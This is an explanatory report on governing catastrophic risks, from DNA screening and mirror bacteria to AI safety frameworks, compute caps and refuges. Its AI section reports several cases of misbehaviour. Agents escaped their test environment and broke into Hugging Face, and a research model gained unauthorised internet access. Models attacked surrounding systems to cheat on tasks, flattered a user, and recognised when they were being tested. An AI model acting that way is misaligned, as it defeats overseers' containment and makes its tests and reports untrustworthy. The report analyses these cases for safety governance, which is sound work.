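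Joining a screening scheme also doesn't guarantee that a supplier checks orders well. Zakaria and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers posed as an invented organisation with no laboratory and ordered genetic material from a dangerous virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's own screening consortium. The exercise took place under voluntary screening, before the American policy of 2026, so it doesn't show what NIST's tests will achieve. AI makes screening harder because it can help design sequences that work like known dangerous ones but look different. Suppliers have updated their software in response, with mixed results.

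Congress could close the gap in U.S. coverage. NTI wants it to merge S. 3741 with a related House bill, H.R. 10197, and apply the checks to every supplier. A law would also last longer than the current policy, which a later president can change.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost entirely one form of each. Their proteins are made of "left-handed" units, and their DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some of these are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would be a whole organism made from the opposite forms.

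In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning. Immune systems, viruses that attack bacteria, and microscopic predators all recognise their targets partly by molecular shape. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants while little in nature kept it in check. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had once seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds as they studied the danger. They thought it would be at least a decade before anyone could make one.

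UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі* quotes the proposal that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would pose no extraordinary danger. Funders should refuse to support work aimed at making them, but research on mirror molecules should continue with oversight. The proposal explicitly ruled out the Asilomar solution. Even a mirror bacterium with engineered weaknesses was too dangerous, because containment might fail or the organism might evolve, and one escape could be irreversible.

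RAND's *Mirror Life*, which accompanies a July 2026 strategy for the US government, adds that once somebody has made a viable mirror organism, knowledge of how to make and modify it could spread quickly. The usual practice of watching a technology develop and managing harm as it appears would then be useless, so prevention is the only reliable defence.

#### Meetings and official positions

Scientists discussed the proposal in 2025 at a meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, and then at conferences in Paris and Manchester. Another conference took place at the National University of Singapore on 28 September 2026. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* also summarises the views of several official bodies. The scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General warned in 2026 that mirror cells could, in some scenarios, spread among people or in the environment, with potentially catastrophic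 results. The World Health Organization agreed that they were at least about a decade away.

British government advisers stressed the uncertainty. Reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system, but they might also prevent it from using some of the mechanisms by which bacteria infect ordinary cells. Nobody has observed such an organism, so neither possibility has been tested directly. Researchers can still study how immune systems respond to single mirror molecules. The proposal would lift the ban if there were compelling evidence of safety, but that evidence would have to come from indirect work of this kind, since making the organism to test it would defeat the ban's purpose.

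A US policy of July 2026 that may cover mirror life forbids federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* reports that the policy defines such research by its outcomes, such as an organism that disrupts immunity or resists treatment, rather than by a list of named pathogens. A mirror bacterium would probably fit that definition, and РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that the policy papers also mention mirror organisms by name. Like the DNA policy, the restriction is tied to federal funding and does not bind other countries or private funders.

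#### Where to draw the line

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts a ban on complete mirror organisms but wants to keep research on small mirror molecules. MK.ru's *Учёные приблизились к созданию очень опасных искусственных организмов* (2026), which summarises an article in *The Economist*, says that specialists at the Craig Venter Institute, a leading centre for synthetic biology, support work on molecules as long as it doesn't lead directly to bacteria. It is hard to specify which work would lead "directly" to bacteria.

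The main dispute is over whether to prohibit making mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes are the structures in a cell that assemble proteins. A mirror version could make long mirror proteins that chemists now struggle to produce, but a mirror cell would also need one. Prohibiting mirror ribosomes would leave a wide margin of safety but give up some useful medicines. If only living mirror cells were prohibited, medicine would lose almost nothing, but laboratories could prepare most of the parts, leaving little time to react if someone decided to build a mirror cell.

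Deciding where to stop depends on how much closer each step brings researchers to creating mirror life, which they don't yet know well. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* states that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor. A team there is assessing the technical steps, the costs and the effect of progress in neighbouring fields. This work creates the information hazard discussed earlier, because a good map of the steps would help regulators decide where to set limits but could also help someone create mirror life. The team says it will work to keep such hazards small.

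Some proposals avoid the question. *The Economist*, for example, suggested controlling orders for unusual biochemical components and limiting the help that AI systems give with such work. Checking orders would require few changes to the systems DNA suppliers already use. It would also affect few buyers, since few laboratories have a reason to order these materials in large quantities.

### What made the rules possible to write

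None of these cases required a precise probability. The biologists at Asilomar ranked experiments without agreeing on the odds of an epidemic, and the mirror-life proposal rested only on the judgement that the worst outcome would be irreversible and the benefits were replaceable. In both cases most of the useful research could continue, so the researchers who had to comply gave up little. Researchers would have given up even less under the Foresight guidelines, but only because no one was doing the work they covered.

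It also helped when many paths to harm shared a step that an existing body already controlled. The NIH in 1976 and the White House in 2026 both attached conditions to research money, which let them act without waiting for Congress, but neither could compel privately funded laboratories to comply. Rules for mirror bacteria will probably have the same gap, although such a large and expensive project would be harder to fund privately than an order of DNA.

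These rules were easier to check because they applied to physical objects with definable properties. An inspector can measure how many weakened bacteria survive, or see whether a machine refuses an unauthorised job. Inspectors cannot check for "research that leads towards mirror life" in the same way until scientists agree on which components count. The same problem will arise wherever a dangerous product is built from useful parts.

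Whether a rule works depends as much on the intentions of the people it governs as on its wording. Containment levels and safer nanofactories work for people who want to avoid an accident and will usually cooperate. Checks on DNA orders also have to stop people who lie about who they are. These checks are the most detailed of the measures and have by far the longest record of being deliberately tested, but when researchers lied to 38 suppliers, two refused the order.

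## What concrete measures exist for advanced AI, and how have they held up?

The checks on DNA orders guard against dishonest customers. Measures for advanced AI have to guard against dishonest users and also against a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. Developers carry out most of these measures, but limits on computing power and an international halt would need governments.

| Measure | Who acts | Trigger | Mechanism | Test of success |
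|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Developer | Every new model | Rewards good behaviour and discourages harmful behaviour | How the model behaves in tests and in use |
| Frontier safety framework | Developer | A model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability | Stronger safeguards, or a halt to release or training | The safeguards work before the next step begins |
| Security for model weights | Developer | Usually the same capability levels | Limits who can copy the trained model | Specialists who try to steal it fail |
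| Restricted release | Developer | A model with dangerous skills is ready for use | Gives the strongest functions only to approved users | Little misuse, and little obstruction of honest work |
| Outside audit | Independent testers | A planned release or a fixed date | Checks the developer's claims | The testers can confirm that faults are gone |
| Limit on computing power | States | A training run exceeds a set size | Approval, monitoring or prohibition | Inspectors can account for all large groups of chips |
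| International halt | A coalition of states | An agreement takes effect | Bans large training runs and some research | Nobody, inside or outside the coalition, breaks the limit |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews the evidence on technical safeguards and companies' policies. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report finds that safeguards have improved but that none reliably prevents harm in every setting.

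### Training models to behave safely

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers don't write these numbers by hand, so they can't simply insert a rule against causing harm. Developers rely mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training changes the weights to make the kinds of answers they prefer more likely.

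Approval is an imperfect substitute for good behaviour. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the five-seven-five syllable pattern. The model calls it lovely and doesn't mention the fault. The flattery is mostly harmless here, but the same habit could lead a model to reassure an engineer about a faulty safety system. Ratings also give poor guidance when raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, as with complicated medical advice, or disagree about what a good answer would be.

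Developers also look for requests that make a model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. This "adversarial training" requires an example of each kind of failure, so developers lag behind anyone who finds a new one. One crowdsourced project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. A model trained without virology papers should be less helpful to someone working on a virus. Filtering works better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and it is expensive and error-prone on enormous datasets. It is especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can switch off a filter outside the model more easily than they can restore knowledge that was left out of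 its training.

Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes it harder to tell whether any of this training has worked and means a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. If a model completes 1,000 tests without a failure, and the tests resemble real use, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that handles 10 million tasks a day could still fail 30,000 times. If the model recognises the tests, the results no longer support even that limit on the failure rate.

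### Capability levels and the safeguards they trigger

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish one, and 12 companies published or updated theirs in 2025. Most frameworks cover advanced cyberattacks, systems that can act on their own, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

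Some measures for advanced AI are "if-then commitments" by developers. For example, a developer commits to adding stronger security, limits on use and real-time monitoring if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. As with the Asilomar rules, nobody has to estimate how likely an attack is.

The frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare require very different responses at their highest levels.

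| Developer | Highest level with a stated response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt further development until safeguards and security meet a set standard |
| Meta | Critical | Stop development |
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | AI Safety Level 3 | Meet stricter standards for deployment, security or both |
| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | No public release without suitable safeguards |
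| Microsoft | High or critical | Further review and safeguards |
| Nvidia | Model risk 5 | A detailed assessment, which an independent committee must approve |

Nvidia gives its own AI ethics committee as an example of an independent committee. The other companies also make these decisions internally. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a forum post comparing several frameworks, internal councils at Google DeepMind approve the response when a model reaches an alert level. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership and a committee of its board. So the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for, or govern, the company that would lose money if it had.

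Terms such as "meaningfully help" leave those people a lot of discretion. A few developers, including xAI, instead set thresholds as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but benchmarks go out of date. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one test of cyber skills. OpenAI was concerned that the model might already have seen the answers in training, so it built a private version of the test from 20 more recent flaws.

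Aviation and nuclear regulators often set numerical limits on risk, such as a maximum acceptable chance of a serious accident per year. AI developers' frameworks typically describe a model's capabilities instead. These are easier to test than the probability that the model will cause a disaster, but a company could meet every requirement without anyone knowing how much risk remained.

### Protecting the weights and limiting access

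Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, so several other safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure. Frameworks generally require stronger security as models become more capable. For example, at its third level of risk, the Emirati company G42 requires encryption and the approval of several people for access.

It is hard to tell whether security for model weights works, because a skilled thief may leave no trace. An organised attempt by outside specialists to copy the weights would be better evidence than a year without a known theft. Security also offers no protection if the developer publishes the weights, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

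Restricted release lets some people use a model before others. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly without its strongest functions. A small group of testers would use those functions first, followed by people doing defensive work under the Daybreak Blue programme. This gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same help, so it is a small example of differential technological development.

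OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A developer that reported only how often it blocked misuse could make a very crude restriction look successful.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to obtain forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% matters if an attacker can keep trying. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

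1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

The 59% figure shows why developers need several layers of protection even when each one looks strong. It is not the failure rate of the whole system, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses other filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

### Outside tests and safety cases

A company that tests its own product has an incentive to accept a favourable result. Outside testers lack that incentive but depend on the company for time and access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a general way past the safeguards of an OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

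Much the same happened in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, where METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs. In both exercises, testers found faults that the developer had missed. A useful audit rule would also give testers the right to check the corrected version, and would specify who must wait for their answer.

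As of early 2026, no standardised outside audits checked whether developers followed their frameworks. One company might therefore invite testers for a day and another for three months, and both could truthfully claim an independent review.

A safety case could give auditors something definite to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them before AI developers did. The developer states a claim, such as "this model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without permission", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each one. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step. Because the developer has to show that the system is safe, missing evidence counts against release.

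*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the use of safety cases from deployment to development, including training. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring them before frontier training runs. A safety case written before training can't rely on tests of the finished model, so it would have to draw on results from smaller models, the isolation of the training environment and the ability to stop the run. A forecast from smaller models could be wrong if the large one develops an unexpected skill, so isolation and the ability to stop the run would have to keep it safe even if the forecast failed.

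A safety case can also contain a mistake, as Ord and colleagues pointed out. Independent reviewers might reduce this risk, especially if they could block the training run and did not depend on the developer for future work.

### What happened to the promises in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early AI safety policies it compared all set conditions for halting development and deployment if a developer's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

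The change has a plausible defence, because if one careful company stops and its rivals continue, dangerous models may arrive almost as soon from less careful developers. But the new condition releases the company from its pledge when a rival is close behind, which is when it is most likely to want to continue without adequate safeguards. The original pledge had a clear trigger and action. The revision made the trigger depend partly on other companies, and the company could make that change without anyone's permission.

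An incident in July 2026 tested OpenAI's commitments more directly. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has reported similar events during its own tests.

The capability levels in OpenAI's framework did not prevent this. The company had not designated any model as Critical, the level that requires a halt. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI says the safeguards then used on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, it already had a suitable measure but had not applied it to its own research. Rules that take effect at release cannot prevent damage that a model does during testing.

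#### The first pause

OpenAI then slowed its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained and tested smaller models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources towards safety.

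Some of the new rules are quite precise. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is therefore clear who must act, when and how. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power an activity uses, so a competitor that skipped it would save a substantial sum. A model could also continue for up to an hour within these limits, which may be too long if it works much faster than people do.

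#### Astra reaches the Critical level

In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that the model had. Under its framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
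- It can plan and carry out new kinds of complete attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI treated Astra as potentially Critical for more than three weeks before it was sure, and applied stricter controls in the meantime. That is how a cautious if-then commitment should work. But the framework calls for a halt to further development until safeguards meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI delayed only parts of Astra's development while some training continued under the new controls. OpenAI could reasonably argue that this work met the standard. An outsider could not easily check, because the company was still writing its security requirements during those weeks and judged for itself whether it had met them.

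On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run, and four days later it announced that Astra was safe enough to release. Part of its evidence was a simulated test based on the July incident. Models in the test faced very hard tasks and had a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This suggests a large improvement under those conditions. But OpenAI designed the test after learning about the failure it was meant to detect, and a model might avoid a known kind of failure more reliably than a new one. The result would be even weaker evidence if Astra could tell that it was being tested.

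#### The second pause

Within three weeks of that announcement, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access that it should not have had. The company said it contained the incident, and it again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI tried to break its own isolation measures and repaired the weaknesses it found. It also said the tests gave some evidence that its monitoring worked.

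After a wider review of its models' activity, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. The incidents vary widely in importance, and their number depends partly on how thorough the search was, but they show that the July case was not isolated.

OpenAI's two pauses show that a leading developer can stop expensive work during intense competition. But both were short, and OpenAI alone decided when to begin and end them. They don't show that it would stop for a year if the safety problem took that long to solve, which is the situation the original pledges had to cover.

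### Promises and laws

A law can stop a company from changing its obligations when they become inconvenient. The EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

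Parliament and governments have also delayed part of the Act. Duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will now start in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices will start in August 2028 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The delay leaves the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models in place.

The Commission's AI Office has begun enforcement by requesting information from developers. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked developers how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored them after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Act requires both for very capable models.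 On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which took place in Europe.

The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission did not have a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Developers can't report incidents they don't notice, even when the law requires reporting. She added that the Commission always requests information first and could open investigations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

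American states have also acted. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to be open about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit that law and the EU's code of practice. Disclosure lets outsiders see a framework's weaknesses and compare developers, but it does not by itself fix those weaknesses. An audit requirement would go further by having someone check whether a company follows its framework.

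The federal government has an accord instead of a law. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026 to address what they called super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised part of the terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

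On 3 December the signatories agreed dates for some of them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways.
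- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim for an independent committee of its board to review its compliance.

The dates make the accord much more specific than the September signing. By February 2027 anybody will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. The harder questions are what the auditor may see and whether a bad report would delay a release. The deadlines are promises, so a company that missed one would not be breaking the law.

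The EU's formal powers are stronger, but they are only a few months old, and Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess how new legal requirements affect actual risks. For the worst outcomes, the power to restrict a model before it does harm matters more than fines, but the Commission could use it only if it learned of the danger in time. A model still in testing, as in July, may not be on any market for the Commission to remove it from.

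### Limiting computing power

All the measures so far allow developers to keep building more capable models. Some researchers think this is too dangerous, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. They want states to limit the computing power used for training. Many paths to dangerous AI depend on this computing power, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few manufacturers.

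*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write such a limit as a treaty, using principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team provide a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people continue to use existing AI.

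The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval, monitoring, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Further training of an existing model would be capped lower, at 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model.

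To enforce the limits, states would find existing chips, track new ones, and inspect how their owners use them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

One H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second in the format that the draft uses, so 16 perform up to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Running continuously at full speed, they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which makes a prohibited run on unmonitored chips very slow. But the same chips could reach 10²² in about a week, so somebody could secretly carry out a run that should have had approval.

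#### Why the draft also restricts research

Better methods let developers achieve the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²² after *n* years, where:

3ⁿ = 100, so n ≈ 4.2

After little more than four years, a developer could train a model as capable as those prohibited today without needing permission. A single discovery could shorten that period. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is estimated to have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

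The agreement would therefore ban research that advances general AI or weakens verification, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say such a ban would normally be a bad idea, but they see no alternative. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so inspectors could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The ban would still be much harder to verify than the limit on chips, because ideas can't be counted the way chips in a building can. A researcher working on a permitted application may also discover something with wider uses.

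#### Who would enforce a halt

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its Executive Council. The Council could take new action only if both agreed, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff. This would give both countries a reason to join, since neither could use the institution against the other, but it would also make it hard for the Council to rule against either one. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's independent efforts to check on the other.

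A country that developed superintelligence anyway would first face diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could use other means to disrupt its work. As with Bostrom's proposal for pre-emptive force, governments would have to act on a forecast. The draft makes the decision somewhat easier by treating any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so officials would have to prove the run's size but not its purpose.

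Verification depends on finding the chips. Countries and companies already own large numbers of them, and each side would suspect the other of hiding some. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access, because devices that let chips report their own use are still at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues note that hardware monitoring can't detect every threat and that some versions need special equipment.

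A member could also break the agreement openly. The draft lets existing data centres keep operating, so a state that withdrew could resume training. With 100,000 H100s working at 40% of full speed, a training run would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and reach a hundred times the limit in about a month. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states had dismantled the chips and chip factories. They chose to let data centres keep operating because people could keep the benefits of current AI and governments would be more likely to accept the agreement.

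The rules for leaving an agreement matter a great deal when a breach could be this fast. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares proposals of this kind with START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons. START had detailed verification, a 15-year term and a right to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered a country's supreme interests. Russia later suspended its part in a successor treaty, accusing the United States of not complying. A similar notice period for AI would give other countries six months to respond, but only if the departing state didn't use its chips until the period ended.

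Critics also fear that tracking chips and researchers would strengthen authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that on the present course a handful of people might control a superintelligence with little public oversight. They suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their reply is convincing only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative concentration of power.

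Scher and colleagues admit that the political conditions for the agreement do not exist, so they propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building between governments. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Their case for a full halt starts from a roughly 10% chance of extinction. The worried and sceptical groups in the forecasting project described earlier might both support outside audits, but a halt that could last for decades has large enough downsides that each group's support would depend on its estimate of the risk.

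## What can be done without knowing which catastrophe will come?

Resilience, the third defence layer, requires less agreement about probabilities than a halt to AI development, because it helps people survive and rebuild regardless of what caused the damage. An eruption, an asteroid impact and a nuclear war can all darken the sky, so food that grows in dim light is useful after any of them.

### Engineering for unknown failures

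Jebari (2015), in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, assumes that every list of existential risks is incomplete. He calls the missing dangers "black swan extinction events", after the writer Nassim Taleb's term for rare, severe events that nobody expects. Decision theory with a fixed list of outcomes can't account for an event that isn't on it. Engineers face a smaller version of this problem, for instance in nuclear plants, and give up some performance to protect against their own mistakes.

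One of their methods is the safety factor. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tonnes, its owner might allow only 50, or even 10. The margin protects against rust, a bad weld or an error in the calculation, without anyone having to predict which will occur. Jebari regards humanity's large numbers and wide distribution as a safety factor. He thinks human diversity probably helps too, but nobody can know in advance which kind will matter, and therefore which to prioritize.

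Safety barriers, which resemble the defence layers described earlier, are easier to turn into a concrete intervention. Each barrier should be able to stop the failure on its own, and the barriers should differ so that no single cause can defeat them all. A castle, for example, had a moat, high walls and sometimes a secret way out. Jebari proposes a sealed underground refuge as a barrier against extinction.

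Governments already prepare for different ordinary emergencies together, which is cheaper because they often call for the same kind of response. *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sepasspour, 2023) extends this "all-hazards" approach to global catastrophes. Overarching policies, such as a national risk assessment or a warning system, address these risks as a set. Cross-cutting policies address a field that several risks affect, such as health, infrastructure or foreign policy. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* sorts scenarios by the critical systems they damage, how they spread and why prevention and mitigation fail, which can help identify where risks overlap.

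Sepasspour's recommendations are goals, such as more research, more funding and more policy options. A shared plan can also hide important differences between hazards, so it still needs separate instructions for some of them. For example, a crowded public shelter protects people in a storm but spreads disease in a pandemic.

### How many survivors are enough

Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, tries to work out when a refuge would make a difference. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event with a severity *S* above some level *s* seems to follow a power law:

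P(S > s) = k / sᵅ

Here *k* is a constant, and α determines how quickly larger events become rarer. If α is below 1, the largest events cause most of the expected harm. Hanson cites an estimate of 0.41 for deaths in war. At that value, a war with twice as many deaths is only about 25% rarer.

The law has to break down somewhere, because a war can't kill more people than exist. Hanson compares two ways this could happen. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, any disaster slightly worse than one that kills most people will kill everyone. In his example, the chance of extinction is then roughly 1 in 1,000 per year. If people differ greatly in location, health and supplies, a few will survive even very severe disasters, and the chance that fewer than 100 survive is about 1 in 500,000 per year.

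Refuges are worth building only in the second case. In the first, a disaster almost never leaves humanity close to the minimum number of survivors, so a few extra survivors would rarely matter. The two results differ by a factor of 500 because of an assumption about human variation, which no past disaster has tested at that scale.

The power law may also stop holding, for physical reasons, before events reach the scale of a global catastrophe. Hanson applied it to earthquakes, but Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, replies that rock breaks before it can store enough energy for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6. The 1960 earthquake in Chile was about that size and was nowhere near a global catastrophe.

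Hanson assumes that humanity needs about 100 survivors living near one another, since groups of around 70 people seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas. Ecologists often use a stricter rule, in which a species needs 50 breeding individuals to avoid harmful inbreeding and 500 to keep its ability to adapt. A refuge for 150 people would meet the threshold of 50 but not the threshold of 500, unless it also stored frozen embryos or sperm and eggs.

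### What a refuge would contain

Jebari describes a refuge in enough detail for an architect to begin work.

| Requirement | Jebari's proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 150 people, mostly aged 18 to 40, without a bias towards either sex | Enough to repopulate, and few enough for everyone to know one another |
| Isolation | Underground, far from cities, in a secret place, with doors that lock from inside | Protection from radiation, infection and desperate survivors |
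| Stores | Provisions for at least a few decades, with indoor crops, fish tanks, deep groundwater and a small nuclear reactor | The surface might stay uninhabitable for many years |
| Readiness | Always occupied, with a new group every year or so after some weeks of quarantine | Nobody has to reach the refuge after the disaster starts |
| Recovery | Solar cells, manufacturing equipment, manuals and databases | Survivors could not rely on coal and oil that is easy to extract |

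Refuges would differ from Cold War bunkers mainly in being permanently occupied. If a disease spreads for months before anyone falls ill, people who enter a bunker only after the alarm will bring it in with them. New residents of a refuge could also bring it in if they were quarantined for only a few weeks and the disease stayed hidden for two months. Several refuges could reduce this risk by changing their residents at different times. If six refuges took turns, with one changing its residents every two months, five would always have been closed for at least two months.

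Jebari would choose residents by lot, as American courts choose jurors, with some exemptions and a small payment for lost income. This conflicts with keeping the refuge's location secret, because after 20 years about 3,000 former residents could know it.

Residents with families outside might also open the door too soon. Jebari suggests a temporary automatic lock, triggered by a signal such as a collapse in world share prices, or a rule that a majority must agree to open the door. He admits that too little is known about how people would behave. The small crew sealed inside a large greenhouse for the Biosphere 2 experiment suffered from depression and split into factions. Annual groups of residents would at least let psychologists try different rules before a disaster.

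Hanson disagrees about the stores because a hundred people can't run an industrial society. Their machines would soon break down, and most of their books would describe skills they couldn't use. He would fill a refuge with practising hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, and bring in replacements from a protected region where people still live that way. Humanity might then take up to 20,000 years to return to its present population and productivity, which Hanson considers a small delay compared with extinction. Jebari's equipment would be more useful if many people survived outside and the refuge could help them organise.

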